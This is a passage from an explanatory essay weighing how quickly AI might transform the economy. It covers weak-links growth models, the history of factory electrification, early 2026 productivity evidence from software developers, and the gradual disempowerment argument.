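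0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67 points

or about 35% of the growth. That is still a minority.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do, and only one of the five most important, require nothing but abstract reasoning. The others involve tasks such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and the public will already have lived through large waves of automation. However, the classification was their own guess, and AI could speed up science without doing a scientist's whole job, by doing most of the planning and analysis while people prepare the tissue samples.

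### Bottlenecks

The economist Charles Jones thinks that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of our time, but that its effects will take decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Average American income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. It seems more likely that the economy needed all of these inventions to keep growing at 2% than that none of them mattered much for growth.

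His explanation is "weak links". Most work consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest task limits the whole. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded because a rubber seal failed. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even unlimited amounts of some tasks bring only a limited gain. In a simple version of the model, where AI supplies unlimited amounts of a share *s* of all tasks and the amount of every other task stays the same, output rises by a factor of

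(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

If AI takes over half of all tasks, this gives:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Conversable Economist (2026) describes a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the inputs to production, and output rises by 19%. An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 gives this result, meaning that cognitive labour and other inputs are hard to substitute for each other. With an elasticity of 0.7, output would be five times its original level. So two people could agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether it will be transformative, because they assume different elasticities.

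The same table also applies to the prediction of a century's progress in a decade. If thinking and experiments each make up half of research and σ is 0.7, unlimited thinking makes research only five times as fast when the amount of experimenting stays the same. Epoch uses that value to argue that AI improving its own software would soon run short of computation for experiments. But the value comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch admits that nobody has a good estimate for research. MacAskill and Moorhouse would add that companies would have every reason to do more experiments.

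Jones and Tonetti built weak links into a full model of economic growth and fitted it to American history. They estimate that if nobody had automated any new tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even if the machines of 1950 had improved as fast as machines actually did. This suggests that automating more tasks matters far more than perfecting machines at a few. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated, a step they call "heroic".

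In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the second result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. In both cases growth speeds up for decades, but it explodes only when the last weak links disappear. If the model is right, ordinary growth in 2035 would be poor evidence that AI won't be transformative.

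Their critics think even the fast scenario is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor cites one of Jones's scenarios, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, partly because of doubts that the economy must keep performing a fixed set of tasks. People do sometimes find a way to do without a slow task altogether, as Fogel argued about railways. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks bottlenecks explain most of the gap between economists and people in the AI industry. The experts surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve, so news of another impressive model is unlikely to change many of their minds.

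### Why electricity took decades

Economists who expect a delay often cite Paul David's 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. David asked why computers had done so little for productivity and found a similar puzzle in factories around 1900. Electric power had been on sale for almost twenty years, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines. They didn't supply half until about 1920.

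A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. When owners first switched to electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But they often needed a new factory to get these benefits, and it made no sense to knock down a good one. Architects and managers also had to learn how to design and run factories that used separate motors. Productivity in American manufacturing finally rose quickly in the 1920s.

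Anyone who judged electricity by its famous breakthrough would have expected the gains forty years too early, but someone who gave up on it in 1900 would also have been wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will follow the same path. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they separate four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. They still consider AI important despite calling it "normal", and compare it to electricity. They noticed that many readers came round to their view after GPT-5 disappointed people, and they thought this was a mistake. They predict slow effects even if models improve quickly, so a disappointing model doesn't support their theory any more than a breakthrough refutes it.

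They are also sceptical of figures that seem to show rapid adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but trying a chatbot is different from reorganising a hospital around one. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

The best objection to the view that AI will be adopted slowly is that AI might help with its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect fast adoption think that advanced AI could adjust to each organisation and learn on the job, while competition pushes firms to use it. They also argue that even a transformative technology would be expected to raise productivity only after a delay. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,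 accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. But a better model can't change the law by itself, and they still expect courts, regulators and hospitals to be slow.

### What happened in 2026

AI had made its first great discoveries by the end of 2026. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI reported in his article on pretraining loss that the company's models had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

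These results count against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence about AI's effect on the economy. By the share-times-saving rule, a proof is worth almost nothing because hardly anyone pays for theorems. Most of its value would have to come through later research. One would also expect AI to succeed first in mathematics, since the work needs no animal experiments or factories and a computer can check the answer. The results therefore fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction about which fields would speed up most, but they don't show that medicine will speed up too.

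Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over much ordinary work before it could fully replace researchers. AI still hasn't replaced researchers, so the prediction hasn't failed. But AI has produced groundbreaking mathematics while adoption in ordinary work remains patchy, which raises a difficulty for their view. Census Bureau surveys show that only a minority of American businesses use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and pay and employment have risen even in some jobs that AI seemed likely to take over.

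Software is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

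| Measure of output | Multiple of level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any. Someone could use this one study to argue that AI has made programmers 17 times as productive or that it has done nothing for the people who use software.

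Neither extreme is right. Lines of code are a poor measure, because a model can easily write more of them than a job needs. App store figures leave out the software that companies write for themselves, and people may take a while to find good new apps. Releases seem the fairest measure here. If developers made 30% more releases with the same labour, the cost of each fell by about 23%. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so the rule gives

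0.02 × 0.23 ≈ 0.5%

That would be a substantial gain from one industry, and nobody could name the invention responsible for it. The estimate is probably too high if the extra releases were less useful than the old ones.

Demirer and colleagues think people who review code and manage releases have become the bottleneck, and they estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This is some of the first direct evidence for weak links in AI. But they didn't assign the tools at random, and keen developers may have adopted them just before working harder. The researchers checked for this by matching on earlier activity and by testing coding tools without AI. The data end in early 2026, and later agents may need less review. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects on employment, output or productivity would probably take years to appear in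 the data, so both Jones and his critics would expect modest results so far.

### Harm that builds gradually

People who judge AI's benefits by looking for a single breakthrough like penicillin may judge its dangers by looking for a single disaster, such as a machine seizing power. They could then miss a danger that builds gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future through many small steps, even if no AI ever tried to take over.

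Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people have less power to make them. Some political scientists see a similar problem in countries where oil revenue funds the government and it doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also thought people's losses of influence over different institutions would reinforce one another. For example, richer AI-run firms could lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws could make human workers even less necessary.

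Suppose that people earn 60% of national income by working, and this share shrinks by 3% a year. In the first year it falls by less than two percentage points, which a recession could easily hide. After 30 years it is

60% × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 24%

There might be no single year in which it seemed right to declare an emergency. Younger people would also not remember the earlier figure, which is the problem of shifting baselines again.

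But people would probably notice. In the frozen lake experiment, even the people who saw only temperatures noticed the trend. Statistics offices publish labour's share of income, and people notice when they lose their jobs. Epoch expects automation to spread across the whole economy and therefore to be highly visible. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that slow adoption gives voters, courts and regulators many chances to step in.

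Noticing may not be enough, however. Each firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI may be acting sensibly, and a firm that refuses may go out of business. Countries could face the same pressure from rivals. This is the strongest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and it doesn't rely on visibility bias. The weakest part is probably the assumption that people would lose political power along with their jobs. Pensioners don't work, yet governments still court their votes. In a very rich economy, voters could also tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Jones notes that rich countries already redistribute a great deal, though he thinks the transition might be hard.

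It is also sensible to watch for sudden disasters. The delays that hold back AI's benefits don't protect anyone from criminals, because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Weak links could make an attack more damaging, since breaking one essential part of the financial system may stop the rest from working. A government would be equally exposed if it prepared only for gradual harm or only for a catastrophe.
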